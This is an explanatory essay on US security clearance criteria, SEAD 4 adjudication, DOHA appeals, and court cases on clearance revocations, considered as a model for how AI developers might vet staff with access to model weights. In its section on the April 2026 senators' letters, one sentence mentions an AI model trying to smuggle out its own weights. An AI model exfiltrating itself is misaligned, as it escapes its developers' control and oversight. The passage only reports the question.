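# US security clearance criteria on allegiance, foreign influence and foreign preference as a model for AI developers

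## Security clearances and why AI developers are considering their criteria

A security clearance is a decision by the United States government that a person is eligible for access to classified information. The official term, "national security eligibility", also covers eligibility for sensitive positions, which are jobs whose holders could damage national security with or without access to classified information. Officials cannot be sure that an applicant will never pass documents to a foreign intelligence service, so they study the applicant's past to judge how far to trust their future conduct.

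The US government judges clearance applicants against 13 written criteria, the adjudicative guidelines. The first three deal with a person's relation to the United States and to other countries: allegiance to the United States, foreign influence and foreign preference. These three have recently become relevant outside government because a few private companies, the AI developers, now build models that US senators regard as prime targets for Chinese espionage. Some employees of these companies could copy such a model. The companies cannot grant clearances, but they could apply similar criteria to their own staff.

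### From sponsor to continuous vetting

Only a sponsor can put a person forward for a security clearance, and only for a particular job that requires one. The sponsor must be a federal agency or a contractor that the government has already approved for classified work. At the intelligence agencies, the candidate must hold a conditional job offer before the process can start, according to the U.S. Intelligence Community's *Security Clearance Process*.

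The candidate then fills in a long questionnaire, usually Standard Form 86 (SF-86). The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) describes answering it as voluntary, but the investigation cannot be completed if a candidate leaves out requested information. People who give false answers can lose their jobs, be barred from federal service or be prosecuted. Investigators may also compare the answers with those the same person gave on earlier forms.

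Next, investigators pull a credit report, search federal agency records and look into the candidate's background. Some intelligence agencies add a polygraph test or a psychological examination, and their whole process takes nine to twelve months on average. The investigation alone can be much shorter. First-time investigations in the high-risk tier averaged 82 days between April and June 2026, according to the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) from the Performance Accountability Council, the interagency body that oversees vetting reform.

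After the investigation, a trained official called an adjudicator weighs the findings against the guidelines and decides the case. The adjudicator must consider all reliable information about the person, past and present, favorable and unfavorable. Officials call this rule the whole-person concept, and it comes with nine factors for judging conduct. Eligibility must be "clearly consistent with the interests of the United States", and any remaining doubt counts against the applicant, whereas in a criminal court it favors the defendant. The standard is deliberately strict because the government would rather turn away some trustworthy people than admit one spy.

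The Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals (DOHA) hears the cases of contractor employees whom the Defense Department does not want to clear. In one case, the applicant submitted the form on October 24, 2024. On May 20, 2025, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) sent a "statement of reasons", a written list of its concerns, which in this case were about drugs. The applicant answered in September and chose to have an administrative judge decide on the written record. The judge denied the clearance, but the applicant had received written reasons, a chance to reply and a decision from someone outside the agency that raised the concerns.

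The government continues to check people after granting them a clearance. For a long time it reinvestigated them at fixed intervals, and a person's circumstances could change a great deal between two checks. Continuous vetting replaces those periodic reinvestigations with ongoing automated record checks, and investigators can follow up on alerts. DCSA stopped offering the old reinvestigations at the end of June 2026, with a few exceptions, according to the Performance Accountability Council. People still have to report on themselves. According to DCSA's guidance for contractors (2026), they must update their questionnaire every five years. They do this on a new form, the Personnel Vetting Questionnaire, which is due to replace the SF-86 and two other forms. People submitted only a little over 300 of the new questionnaires in the spring quarter.

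The security clearance system exists to vet people who do the government's work. A guide for applicants from the research organization RAND quotes OPM's definition of personnel vetting, which covers people "working for or on behalf of the government". The governing directive likewise applies to people who work for the executive branch, or seek to, and to others whose jobs require access to classified information or count as sensitive. A sensitive position is one "within or in support of an agency" whose holder could cause "a material adverse effect on the national security".

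An engineer who can copy the country's most capable AI model fits the second half of that definition rather well, but the first half excludes them if the model is a commercial product and the job involves no government work. An AI developer with a classified contract can sponsor clearances for the people who work on that contract. It cannot put the rest of its research staff through the same process just to find out whether they are trustworthy.

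### The 13 guidelines and the text that governs them

The criteria appear in the *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017), usually cited as Security Executive Agent Directive 4, or SEAD 4. The Director of National Intelligence serves as Security Executive Agent, the official who sets vetting policy for national security jobs. The guidelines, lettered A to M, cover allegiance to the United States (A), foreign influence (B), foreign preference (C), sexual behavior (D), personal conduct (E), financial considerations (F), alcohol consumption (G), drug involvement and substance misuse (H), psychological conditions (I), criminal conduct (J), handling protected information (K), outside activities (L) and use of information technology (M).

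Each guideline opens with a statement of the concern, followed by two lists. Disqualifying conditions are facts that raise the concern and may lead to denial, and mitigating conditions are facts that reduce or remove it. SEAD 4 calls for an "overall common sense judgment" rather than a points tally, and a single serious fact can be enough for denial.

Most of the guidelines from D to M have some counterpart in ordinary working life. A bank may care about an applicant's debts and a trucking company about drinking. Guidelines A, B and C are different in kind, because they concern a person's relation to a state:

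| Guideline | What worries the adjudicator |
|---|---|
| A, allegiance | The person supports or sympathizes with acts against the United States, or puts another country's interests above its interests |
| B, foreign influence | Relatives, friends, money or property abroad divide the person's loyalty or give someone a means of pressure |
| C, foreign preference | The person acts in ways that show a preference for another country over the United States |

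The three criteria overlap less than their names suggest. Someone with no sympathy for a foreign government may still raise a concern under Guideline B (foreign influence), because that government can put pressure on a parent or sibling. The concern is about the person's situation and does not imply disloyalty.

SEAD 4 took effect on June 8, 2017, and was still in force more than nine years later. On September 1, 2026, an Energy Department administrative judge applied its June 2017 guidelines in refusing to restore a person's access (Harmonick, 2026, *Administrative Judge Decision*). The Performance Accountability Council's spring 2026 report is weaker evidence that the criteria have not changed. It covers new forms, new investigative standards and the end of periodic reinvestigations, but doesn't mention new criteria. The reform has changed how the government collects and updates information,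 but not the criteria for judging it.

Anyone drafting a company policy could easily copy the wrong text. SEAD 4 supersedes all earlier criteria, but legal websites still carry Part 147 of Title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations, an earlier set of guidelines with the same letters and nearly the same titles. The two texts differ on details that could decide a case. In the Code of Federal Regulations' *Guideline A—Allegiance to the United States*, a person could mitigate a past association with a violent group by having had "no recent involvement". Under SEAD 4, the passage of time helps only if a recurrence is unlikely and the episode casts no doubt on the person's present reliability, trustworthiness or allegiance. When the Energy Department adopted the directive in a rule in the Federal Register (2017), it said the new standards did not differ in substance from the guidelines it had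 been using, which may be fair as a summary.

### What an AI developer has to protect

An AI developer's most valuable asset is its model weights, the files of learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who copies them can run the model without repeating the training, given enough computing hardware. In April 2026, two US senators said that taking the weights is more like stealing a finished product than stealing a blueprint. The owner still has the original files after a theft, but cannot usefully recover the stolen copy because it can be copied again.

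Training methods are a second asset. They include code, data recipes and accumulated knowledge of what works and what fails. They are in one respect harder to guard, because researchers remember much of this, and controls on file transfers do little to stop them from taking it to their next job, legally or illegally.

The staff problem is sharper for models that a developer has finished training but not released, because the public has no access to them and everyone with legitimate access is an insider. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican from Indiana, asked about the security of such models in a letter to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which Banks's office (2026) published as *Sen. Banks Recommends Oversight of Unreleased AI Models*. He quoted the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, as saying that the best models in the world are known only to the staff of the companies that made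 them. He asked how well these models are protected from theft and how hard it would be for China to steal the weights of the most powerful ones.

An insider is a person with authorized access who could use it to do harm, knowingly or not. Outside attackers have to break through a company's defenses, but an engineer who needs the weights to do the job is already past most of them, and a company that locked out every such engineer could not build models. A foreign service that fails to break in may also try to recruit someone who works there, or threaten that person's family. Encryption and access controls can limit how many people can copy a model and record what those people do, but the company still has to decide whom to trust with the remaining access, which is the kind of decision clearance criteria are meant to guide.

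### The letters of April 2026

AI developers now face that question from Congress. On April 29, 2026, Senator Banks and Chuck Grassley, the Iowa Republican who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to the chief executives of nine companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab. Banks's office published the standard text of the letter in *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector* (2026). Axios reported in *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards* that lawmakers were now focusing on insider access as well as hacking.

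The senators cited a criminal case and a report as evidence. Earlier in 2026, a jury had convicted a Chinese national, a former Google employee, of stealing proprietary information about the company's AI development. The report, from April 2025, was on weaknesses in AI research. According to the senators' summary of it, China's Ministry of State Security targets ethnic Chinese people as a matter of policy, the Chinese authorities intimidate people abroad who work on advanced AI, and those with family or money on the mainland are especially exposed. The conviction shows that an employee of a leading company took AI secrets, but not how often this happens. The letter contains no figures on how many employees have come under pressure.

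Of the nine questions, four go to the staff directly. The senators wanted to know:

- how the company vets and monitors people in roles with privileged access, and how it detects insider threats
- how many people have direct or indirect access to model weights or closely related assets, and how that number has changed
- how many Chinese nationals the company employs, and how many of them have such access
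- which roles, if any, are so sensitive that the company closes them to Chinese nationals, and what screening applies to the most sensitive roles

The remaining questions covered industry-wide weaknesses, the security of the weights, help from Congress and the company's policy on telling the government about a theft. One was about what a company would do if an AI model tried to smuggle out weights, a danger that vetting employees will not address. On May 14, Senator Banks's office (2026) released another letter, which included a question about how companies should alert the government if China steals an advanced system's weights.

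The senators asked for answers by May 26, although Axios gave the date as May 20. No company's reply seems to have become public. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley, Banks Press American AI Companies on Chinese Espionage Safeguards* had no replies attached in early June, after both dates. Outsiders therefore do not know how many people at these companies can access the weights or what checks those people went through.

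The senators' evidence is largely about ties, such as a family that a foreign government can threaten or money that it can seize, but two of their questions are about nationality. A count of Chinese nationals would miss a naturalized American whose parents live in Shanghai, which is the kind of tie adjudicators examine under Guideline B, and would include a Chinese citizen with no close family left in China. Nationality is much easier to look up than ties are, and the government has also used it to restrict access to AI models. According to Senator Gillibrand's office (2026), the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to suspend access to two models for foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees inside the United States.

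Compared with a rule of that sort, the clearance guidelines look attractive. They focus on a person's particular circumstances and list facts in the person's favor as well as facts against, and SEAD 4 prohibits discrimination by race or national origin. They are also free to read. RAND advises anyone thinking of applying for a job that needs a clearance to read them in full, and a company's security team can do the same. But the government wrote the guidelines for adjudicators working in a system with its own investigators, legal penalties for lying and a route of appeal. With narrow exceptions, only US citizens can hold a clearance, whereas AI developers recruit from all over the world.

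An AI developer that wants to use Guidelines A, B and C for its most sensitive roles therefore needs to find out whether a private employer can adopt the criteria at all, and what is missing when it applies them without the government's investigators, legal authority and outside review.

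## How a case is weighed, decided and appealed

Difficult clearance cases usually have both disqualifying and mitigating facts. Security Executive Agent Directive 4 (SEAD 4) sets out the method for weighing them in the second paragraph of its Appendix A. Older rules, mostly in executive orders, govern what happens when an applicant disputes the result. A private company could copy the weighing method almost word for word, but the dispute rules are harder to copy because they grew out of the kind of lawsuit against the government that employees cannot bring against a private employer.

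### The adjudicator's method

Under the whole-person concept, an adjudicator examines "a sufficient period" of someone's life and must reach an affirmative conclusion that the person is "an acceptable security risk". Every approval therefore leaves some risk, but an adjudicator cannot approve an applicant merely because nobody found anything bad. Someone who spent ten years in a country where US investigators can check almost nothing may be denied clearance because the adjudicator has too little information.

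Adjudicators judge conduct by nine factors, such as how serious it was, how long ago it happened and how likely the person is to do it again. These factors work well for drinking, debts or theft but less well for Guideline B (foreign influence), because having a mother in Shanghai, for example, is not conduct and does not call for rehabilitation. Only the factor about pressure and coercion clearly fits such a case.

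A single event can be enough for denial, even if it happened long ago. Several small matters, none sufficient alone, can also lead to denial if they form a recent or recurring pattern of poor judgment, irresponsibility or unstable behavior. An agency that finds reliable, significant and disqualifying information may stop investigating at once, "notwithstanding the whole-person concept", so favorable information about the applicant may never reach the file.

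Taken literally, the rule that any doubt counts against the applicant would exclude everyone, since no adjudicator can be certain about anyone. The requirement to make a common-sense judgment limits the rule, but SEAD 4 sets no threshold for how much doubt is too much, so two careful adjudicators could disagree about the same file without either breaking a rule.

When a current clearance holder comes under suspicion, the adjudicator also considers how the person has dealt with the problem:

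- whether the person reported it voluntarily
- whether the person answered questions truthfully and completely
- whether the person sought help and followed professional guidance, where appropriate
- whether the person has resolved the concern, or probably will
- whether the person's behavior has changed for the better
- whether to suspend the clearance until the case is decided

The first two give people a reason to report their own problems. An employee who tells the security office about a gambling debt is in a better position than one whose debt turns up in a credit check.

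A case has four possible outcomes. The adjudicator can approve the person outright. If a concern is not serious enough for denial, the adjudicator can recommend approval with a warning that further incidents may lead to revocation. If the concern is serious enough for denial but the agency can manage the specific risk, the adjudicator can recommend an exception, for instance with extra monitoring or restricted access. Otherwise the result is denial or, for a current holder, revocation. Agencies normally record the decision and any exception in a government database, so the next agency to review the person can use that record.

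### An engineer who took code

An invented case shows how the factors work together. A 31-year-old engineer needs a clearance for a job with a defense contractor. Four years ago, in her last week at a chip design company, she copied 2,000 files of simulation code to a personal drive, although she had promised in her employment contract not to. She reused a few of them at her next job. Her new employer found out after eight months and gave her a written warning. She deleted the files and told the chip company, which accepted a signed statement and didn't sue. She disclosed all of this on her security questionnaire.

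The case falls under Guideline E (personal conduct), which covers dishonesty, poor judgment and unwillingness to follow rules. It lists releasing an employer's proprietary information as an example of untrustworthy behavior, and breaking a written commitment made as a condition of employment as a separate disqualifying condition. An adjudicator might also cite Guideline K, which covers handling protected information.

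| Factor | Facts of the case | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Nature, extent and seriousness | 2,000 files of valuable code, but no sale and no foreign buyer | Against her |
| Circumstances, including whether she knew what she was doing | She had signed the contract and understood it | Against her |
| Frequency and recency | One act of copying four years ago, then eight months of occasional use | Mostly for her |
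| Age and maturity at the time | 27, with several years of experience | Slightly against her |
| Voluntary participation | Nobody asked her to do it | Against her |
| Rehabilitation and lasting change | She deleted the files, told their owner and has had no complaint since | For her |
| Motivation | She wanted to save time in a new job | Mixed |
| Potential for pressure or coercion | Both employers know, so a blackmailer has little to use | For her |
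| Likelihood of recurrence | A clean record since, but the new job offers the same temptation | Open |

Four of the rows go against her, but they all describe the same week four years ago, while the facts in her favor describe what she has done since, so counting rows would not settle the case. Guideline E also allows mitigation when a person has acknowledged the behavior, taken steps to deal with its causes and is unlikely to repeat it. The outcome depends mostly on the last row, and approval with a warning seems the most likely result. An adjudicator who gave more weight to the doubt rule could also justify denying her.

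Now suppose she deliberately left the written warning off the questionnaire, where applicants have to list warnings for workplace misconduct from the past seven years. Deliberate omission is a disqualifying condition in itself. It also changes several of the other answers, because her latest misconduct is now a lie from a few weeks ago rather than code copied four years ago, her rehabilitation looks like a pretense, and she has a secret that someone could use against her. Refusing to give investigators full and truthful answers normally leads to denial, and a deliberate omission on the form is nearly as serious.

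Nothing in this analysis depends on classified information. An AI developer that hires a researcher from a competitor could apply the same nine factors before giving that person access to model weights. However, the developer would need to know what happened at the previous company, which may not want to share that information.

### A contested contractor case

The engineer works for a contractor, so if the government wants to deny her a clearance, she can contest the decision before DOHA. Department of Defense Directive 5220.6, *Defense Industrial Personnel Security Clearance Review Program* (1992), sets out the procedure. The directive does not cover access to the most closely held material, such as sensitive compartmented information, for which the intelligence agencies have their own rules.

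She first receives the statement of reasons, which must be as detailed as national security permits. She has 20 days to answer in writing and under oath, admitting or denying each allegation. She can then ask for a hearing or let a judge decide on the documents alone. A hearing is usually better if her case depends on whether she has changed, because the judge can watch her answer questions and she can bring her current manager as a witness.

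At the hearing, a lawyer called Department Counsel represents the government. The engineer may bring her own lawyer, present evidence and cross-examine people who made statements against her on disputed points. If a former colleague told investigators that the engineer planned to sell the files, she can question that colleague.

This right has two exceptions. The government may use a statement without producing the witness if the witness is a confidential intelligence source whose exposure would do substantial harm. It may also do so if the witness is dead, seriously ill or unable to appear for another good reason, but only if the statement seems reliable and material and ignoring it would substantially harm national security. In either case, the engineer receives a summary, and whoever decides must take into account that she could not question the source. Only the head of the department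 can then make a final decision against her, after personally reviewing the case. This last condition is clever because it makes secret evidence burdensome to use.

Department Counsel must prove any allegation that the applicant denies. The applicant must then rebut, explain or mitigate whatever she has admitted or Department Counsel has proved. She also bears the final burden of persuading the judge that granting her a clearance is clearly consistent with the national interest, so she loses if the evidence about her reform is evenly balanced.

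The judge issues a written decision with a finding for or against her on every allegation. Either side can file a notice of appeal with the DOHA Appeal Board within 15 days. The board checks whether the record supports the judge's findings, whether the judge followed the procedure, and whether the conclusions were arbitrary or contrary to law. It does not rehear the case or accept new evidence, so if she forgot to submit a letter from the chip company praising her honesty at the hearing, the board would not consider it.

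The people who raise a concern about an applicant are separate from the people who decide on it, but both work within the Department of Defense, so DOHA is not independent in the way that a court is. The department's General Counsel has the power to appoint the judges, the members of the Appeal Board and the lawyers who argue against the applicant, and must also ensure that the judges have "the requisite independence to render fair and impartial decisions".

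The Secretary of Defense can also bypass the whole procedure by determining that the hearing procedures cannot be used consistently with national security. The Secretary cannot delegate this power, and the determination is conclusive. Senior officials can suspend a clearance immediately if continued access poses an imminent threat, and DOHA must then speed up the case.

### From Greene to Egan

Contractor employees have the right to question witnesses because of the case of William Greene, an engineer and general manager at a private company that made equipment for the armed forces. In 1953 the Navy revoked his access to classified information over alleged Communist associations. He lost his job and, in practice, could no longer work in his field. He was given hearings, but the government relied on confidential informants whom neither he nor the board members who judged him ever saw.

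In *Greene v. McElroy* (1959), the Supreme Court ruled for Greene because neither Congress nor the president had clearly authorized a procedure that could end a man's career without letting him confront his accusers. The Court did not decide whether the Constitution would allow such a procedure if either had authorized it.

President Eisenhower responded in February 1960 with Executive Order 10865, which gave contractor employees the rights they still have: written reasons, a reply, a personal appearance, a lawyer, cross-examination and a written result. In 1995 President Clinton's Executive Order 12968 set out review procedures for clearance holders more generally, including government employees. It provides for a written appeal to a panel of at least three people, two of them from outside the security field. The outside members seem to be there to balance the views of security professionals,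 who get used to seeing threats.

An applicant can demand little beyond proper procedure. Thomas Egan lost his job at a naval facility because the Navy denied him a required clearance over his criminal record. He appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' complaints about dismissals. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the board could not review whether the Navy had judged him correctly. The justices reasoned that a clearance decision is a prediction about future behavior, and that it is "not reasonably possible for an outside nonexpert body" to review its substance. The board could still check whether the job required a clearance, whether the Navy had denied one, and whether Egan had received the procedure he was due.

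Building on this, later courts have distinguished between an individual decision about whom to trust, which judges may not second-guess, and the methods officials used to reach it, which judges may examine. Judge Amir Ali traced this distinction in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025). In 1993, for example, the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, agreed to consider whether questions put to clearance holders violated their right against self-incrimination. In *Lee* (2024), the same court refused to review a Justice Department employee's constitutional claims because they challenged the department's reasons for revoking the clearance.

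The distinction is sensible, but it leaves a large gap. Because judges will not examine the reasoning behind a decision, an official who follows every step but decides out of malice is much less likely to end up in court than one who skips the procedure.

### Revocations without a process

Since 2025, the Trump administration has taken clearances away from dozens of people, in some cases by naming them in a presidential document and skipping the procedure. Executive orders and agency rules are meant to protect clearance holders from the officials who run the system. Lawsuits over these actions test whether those protections still work when the instruction comes from the president.

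Mark Zaid, a lawyer who represents intelligence officers, soldiers and whistleblowers, had held a clearance for over two decades. In 2019 he began representing the whistleblower whose complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine led to an impeachment, and Trump called him a "sleazeball" at a rally. In February 2025 Zaid sued the government on behalf of FBI employees. In March he lost his clearance, which the Director of National Intelligence announced on social media. In a memorandum of March 22, Trump then listed him among people whose access to classified information was "no longer in the national interest", and told every agency to revoke any clearance those people held.

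The agencies admitted that they had given Zaid none of the usual process. They argued that courts cannot review clearance decisions and that the normal rules do not apply to decisions by the president. On December 23, 2025, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia rejected both arguments. Judge Ali found that no agency had assessed Zaid individually, so there was no expert prediction to defer to. The memorandum did not mention national security. It also required agencies to act "consistent with existing law", which included the executive orders they had ignored.

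The judge concluded that Zaid's work for clients opposed to the government was the only reason for the revocation. He found that Zaid would probably succeed on three claims: retaliation for protected speech, denial of due process, and interference with his clients' right to a lawyer of their choice. Nobody has a right to a clearance, but the due process claim was likely to succeed because officials had kept Zaid from practicing his profession while publicly accusing him of abusing the public's trust.

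The order is a preliminary injunction, which holds only while the case continues, and it covers only Zaid, not the other people named with him. It leaves agencies free to revoke his clearance through the ordinary procedure. If they did, and a trained adjudicator signed the decision, the rule from *Lee* would make it very hard for Zaid to get a court to examine the agencies' motives.

Four large law firms have won similar cases. The president had issued an order against each firm, telling agencies to suspend its staff's clearances, among other penalties. In May 2025, another judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) struck down the entire order against one of the firms, WilmerHale.

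The government appealed all five decisions, and three judges of the D.C. Circuit were to hear all the appeals on May 14, 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump-Targeted Law Firms Seek to Extend Win Streak in DC Appeal* (2026). The government's lawyer told the judges that presidential orders denying clearances are "not reviewable", even if they target all Asians or all Catholics, according to Curriden (2026), in *DOJ, Four Law Firms Clash at D.C. Court of Appeals*. He took the same position on a president who revoked someone's clearance for refusing to pay a $1 million bribe, according to the report of the hearing in Law360's *Mark Zaid v. Executive Office of the President, et al*.

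The judges seemed divided. Two asked whether a president could really restrict a group's access because of its racial makeup, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Makes Little Headway in Push to Revive Trump Law Firm Orders*. The third, Neomi Rao, said the substance of a revocation was a matter for the executive branch, not the courts, Law & Crime reported. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President* listed the case as ongoing when last updated on July 22, 2026. Zaid has his clearance back in the meantime, according to Law & Crime.

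In August 2025, Trump revoked the clearances of 37 more current and former national security officials. On August 7, 2026, the administration revoked that of Frank Kendall, Air Force Secretary under President Biden, and accused him of disclosing sensitive information about the aircraft from Qatar that now serves as Air Force One. Kendall denies disclosing anything classified. Three days later he said he would sue, and he hired Zaid (Associated Press, *Former Air Force Secretary says he'll sue Trump administration*, 2026). His case may be harder to win than Zaid's because the government has accused him of something specific. To rule for him, a court would have to find that officials skipped the required steps, or else examine a judgment that *Egan* bars courts from reviewing.

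In a related dispute over jobs, a divided Fourth Circuit appeals court in July 2026 upheld an order requiring that fired intelligence officers be allowed to appeal their dismissals, according to Law360's *4th Circ. Says Fired CIA Officers Must Be Allowed To Appeal*. The officers were fired over assignments connected with diversity and accessibility. The government has asked the full court to reconsider, so here too it is resisting review inside its own agencies.

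So far, trial courts have enforced the safeguards when officials openly ignored them. The safeguards are weakest against a president, who can rewrite the executive orders. By its own terms, SEAD 4 creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government. Zaid won because he could also rely on the Constitution.

### An internal appeal at an AI developer

An engineer at a private company starts with much less protection. Most American employees work at will, meaning that their employer can dismiss them at any time for any reason that is not illegal. The constitutional guarantee of due process applies only to governments. An AI developer that no longer trusts an engineer with its model weights can cut off access and end the job the same day, without having to give reasons or hold a hearing.

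A company might still want to offer both. Security teams make mistakes, and an engineer who can answer may quickly explain a log entry that looked alarming. Self-reporting also depends on employees expecting a hearing. An employee whose cousin has just taken a job with a foreign ministry will keep quiet if mentioning it could mean dismissal without one, and the company will lose the information it most needed. The drawbacks are delay, some staff time and the risk of occasionally deciding in favor of the wrong person.

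The company should first give the employee written reasons. These should contain specific allegations that the employee can admit or deny, as in a DOHA case, and not just a sentence about "security concerns". If the company has to protect a source, such as a colleague who reported something in confidence, it can give a summary instead and, following Executive Order 10865, leave any decision against the employee to its most senior executive personally.

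The employee then needs a real chance to answer, with enough time, access to the relevant documents, and permission to bring a lawyer or a colleague. A company can't compel outsiders to testify, but it can require its own staff to answer the accused employee's written questions. It can also cut off the employee's access while the case is open. Suspension on full pay protects the model weights as well as dismissal does, and the company can reverse it.

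The person who decides must be outside the employee's line of management. A research director may be too lenient with an engineer they need for a product launch, or too harsh with one they have quarreled with. The security staff who raised the concern should not decide the case either. DOHA shows that the decision-maker can work for the same organization if somebody protects their independence. This is difficult in a company of a few thousand people, where everyone ultimately reports to the same chief executive. An outside lawyer or retired judge on a fixed contract of several years would be more credible than a vice president, because the company could not easily drop them after an unwelcome decision.

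The three-person panel in Executive Order 12968 is a good model for the appeal. Two members would come from outside the security team, and preferably one from outside the company. The DOHA Appeal Board reviews only for errors and doesn't accept new evidence, but a company that handles five cases a year has little reason to refuse it. The company should also keep anonymized records of past decisions. DOHA publishes its decisions, so applicants and judges can see how similar cases ended. Without such records, two employees with similar foreign bank accounts could get opposite results and never find out.

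The hardest part is the chief executive's power to override this process. Some version of this power is probably unavoidable. The Department of Defense reserves it for the Secretary personally, and a company could likewise require its chief executive to use it personally, explain each use in writing and report it to the board. The Zaid case shows the risk of having the power without such limits. An executive angry with an employee for criticizing the company's safety practices could remove that person's access and give security as the reason, and whistleblower law may or may not help.

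Zaid could sue over the missing procedure because the rules bound the agencies that ignored them. A company's internal policy often gives employees no such claim, since the company can change or disregard it. An AI developer that wants its staff to trust the appeal process would have to write it into their employment contracts, which a court or arbitrator could enforce against the company.

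## How the guidelines judge allegiance

A fair hearing does little for an employee if the criterion is unfair, and allegiance is the hardest of the three criteria to apply fairly, because no record shows what a person feels about a country as a credit report shows their debts. The Security Executive Agent concedes this in SEAD 4: "There is no positive test for allegiance, but there are negative indicators." Adjudicators therefore look for signs that allegiance is missing, since an applicant cannot prove it by reciting a pledge.

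The introduction to the same guidelines nevertheless requires people to be "unquestionably loyal to the United States". Nobody could demonstrate that, so in practice adjudicators have to assume allegiance until something in the file suggests otherwise. In a contested case, the government must prove the facts that suggest a lack of allegiance.

### The text of Guideline A

According to the statement of concern, any reason to suspect a person's allegiance casts doubt on their willingness to protect secrets. The statement gives three indicators: taking part in or supporting acts against the United States, putting another country's welfare or interests above those of the United States, and breaking US law in a way that harms stated US interests. The drafters reasoned that anyone who acts against the country, or encourages people who do, has shown a willingness to compromise its security. This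 inference is fair for a saboteur but much weaker for someone who applauded a riot.

The disqualifying conditions are more specific:

| Disqualifying condition | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Involvement in, support of, training for or advocacy of sabotage, espionage, treason, terrorism or sedition against the United States | A technician attended a terrorist group's training camp |
| Association or sympathy with people who are committing or attempting such acts | An analyst knows that a friend is passing documents to Russia and stays close to him |
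| Association or sympathy with people or groups that advocate, threaten or use force, or use other illegal or unconstitutional means, to overthrow or influence a federal, state or local government | A programmer donates to a militia that threatens state legislators |
| The same, to keep officials from doing their duties | A clerk praises a group that sends death threats to tax inspectors |
| The same, to take revenge for perceived wrongs by a government | A welder writes admiring letters to a man who bombs courthouses |
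| The same, to keep others from exercising their legal or constitutional rights | A guard belongs to a group that attacks voters at polling stations |

Four mitigating conditions can reduce or remove the concern:

- The person did not know about the unlawful aims and cut ties on learning of them.
- The involvement was humanitarian, and US law permitted it.
- The involvement was brief and came from curiosity or academic interest.
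- The circumstances were so unusual, or so much time has passed, that the involvement is unlikely to recur and casts no doubt on the person's present reliability, trustworthiness or allegiance.

A graduate student who spent three months in a militia's chat group while writing a thesis meets the mitigating condition about curiosity. Someone who has openly sympathized with that militia for ten years, understands its aims and has never broken a law meets none of the mitigating conditions. That person has to rely on the adjudicator giving enough weight to the rest of their life under the whole-person concept.

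### Conduct, speech and sympathy

People who explain Guideline A to applicants often describe it as a judgment of conduct rather than opinion. Jeffrey Bennett, a security consultant, wrote on ClearanceJobs, a careers site for people with clearances, that decisions rest on "findings of disloyal activity". In the same article, he suggested that merely "liking" a terrorist organization's social media group could be a violation. A "like" is an activity, but it matters here only because of the opinion it seems to reveal.

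The wording only partly supports the claim. Involvement and training are conduct, advocacy is speech, association is a relationship, and sympathy is a state of mind that others can only infer from what someone says or does. An adjudicator will therefore nearly always have some outward behavior as evidence, but may use it to establish an attitude.

Sean Bigley, then a clearance lawyer, argued in ClearanceJobs that because of the word "sympathy", the government could make a case against a clearance holder who had expressed support online for Edward Snowden or Julian Assange, both of whom had published American secrets. The condition is a little narrower than Bigley suggested, because it covers sympathy with people who "are committing" or attempting such acts, and Snowden's leak is long over. But an adjudicator could still rely on the statement of concern, which mentions encouragement and has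 no such limit.

In May 2023, the FBI told Congress that it had revoked the clearance of one of its own employees, Marcus Allen, because he had expressed sympathy for people who use force or illegal means to keep federal personnel from doing their duties. That reason repeats a condition in Guideline A almost word for word. Empower Oversight (2023), which represents whistleblowers, wrote to the FBI that Allen had made a legally protected disclosure about the FBI's leadership in September 2021. The FBI restored his clearance in 2024. JAG Defense's *Clearance Granted in Case Involving Concerns of Allegiance to the U.S* describes a similar reversal, in which a military officer lost a clearance over Facebook posts, including "terrorist comments", and won it back on appeal. JAG Defense is the law firm that represented the officer, so its account probably favors its client.

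A stated attitude can also count under Guideline C (foreign preference). In the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals' *ISCR Case No. 06-25183* (2008), the Appeal Board reversed a decision in favor of an applicant who had sworn that he saw his loyalty to the United States and to Iran "as equal". The board ruled that the judge should have applied a disqualifying condition under Guideline C because of that statement.

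Guideline A avoids becoming a test of belief mostly because its disqualifying conditions are tied to force and illegal means. An applicant may despise the president, oppose every American war or want to abolish the Senate by constitutional amendment without meeting any of them. This limit is weaker than it looks, though, because the conditions include "any other illegal" means of influencing a government, and many peaceful protests are illegal. Read literally, the guideline covers an engineer who cheers on climate protesters for blocking a highway to pressure a state legislature, since she sympathizes with people who use illegal means to influence a state government. Few adjudicators would deny her a clearance for that, but she would be relying on their common sense rather than on the text.

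### From the loyalty programs to the 2017 wording

Federal officials once went much further. In March 1947, President Truman issued Executive Order 9835, which created a loyalty program for civilian employees of the executive branch. Employees could lose their jobs if there were reasonable grounds to believe they were disloyal. The evidence could include membership in, or "sympathetic association" with, any organization the Attorney General had listed as subversive.

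The government dismissed Dorothy Bailey from the U.S. Employment Service on the word of informants whose names neither she nor the members of her loyalty board knew. At her hearing, a board member asked whether she had ever written to the Red Cross about its practice of separating donated blood by race, and what she thought of it. A federal appeals court upheld her dismissal in 1950, and the Supreme Court left that ruling in place by dividing evenly the following year. By a common estimate, the government's loyalty checks led to about 2,700 dismissals and 12,000 resignations between 1947 and 1956. The resignations are hard to interpret, since some people probably left to avoid a hearing and others would have left anyway.

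President Eisenhower replaced Truman's order in April 1953 with Executive Order 10450. It required agencies to be satisfied that employing someone was "clearly consistent" with national security, a phrase still used in today's standard. The order covered drinking, general reliability and sexual conduct as well as loyalty, and officials used it to drive thousands of gay men and lesbians out of government. Agencies also still considered beliefs and associations. Kendrick Cole, a food and drug inspector, lost his job because of his links to alleged Communists and to a group the government considered subversive. In 1956 the Supreme Court ruled in his favor, because nobody had determined that an inspector in his position could affect national security.

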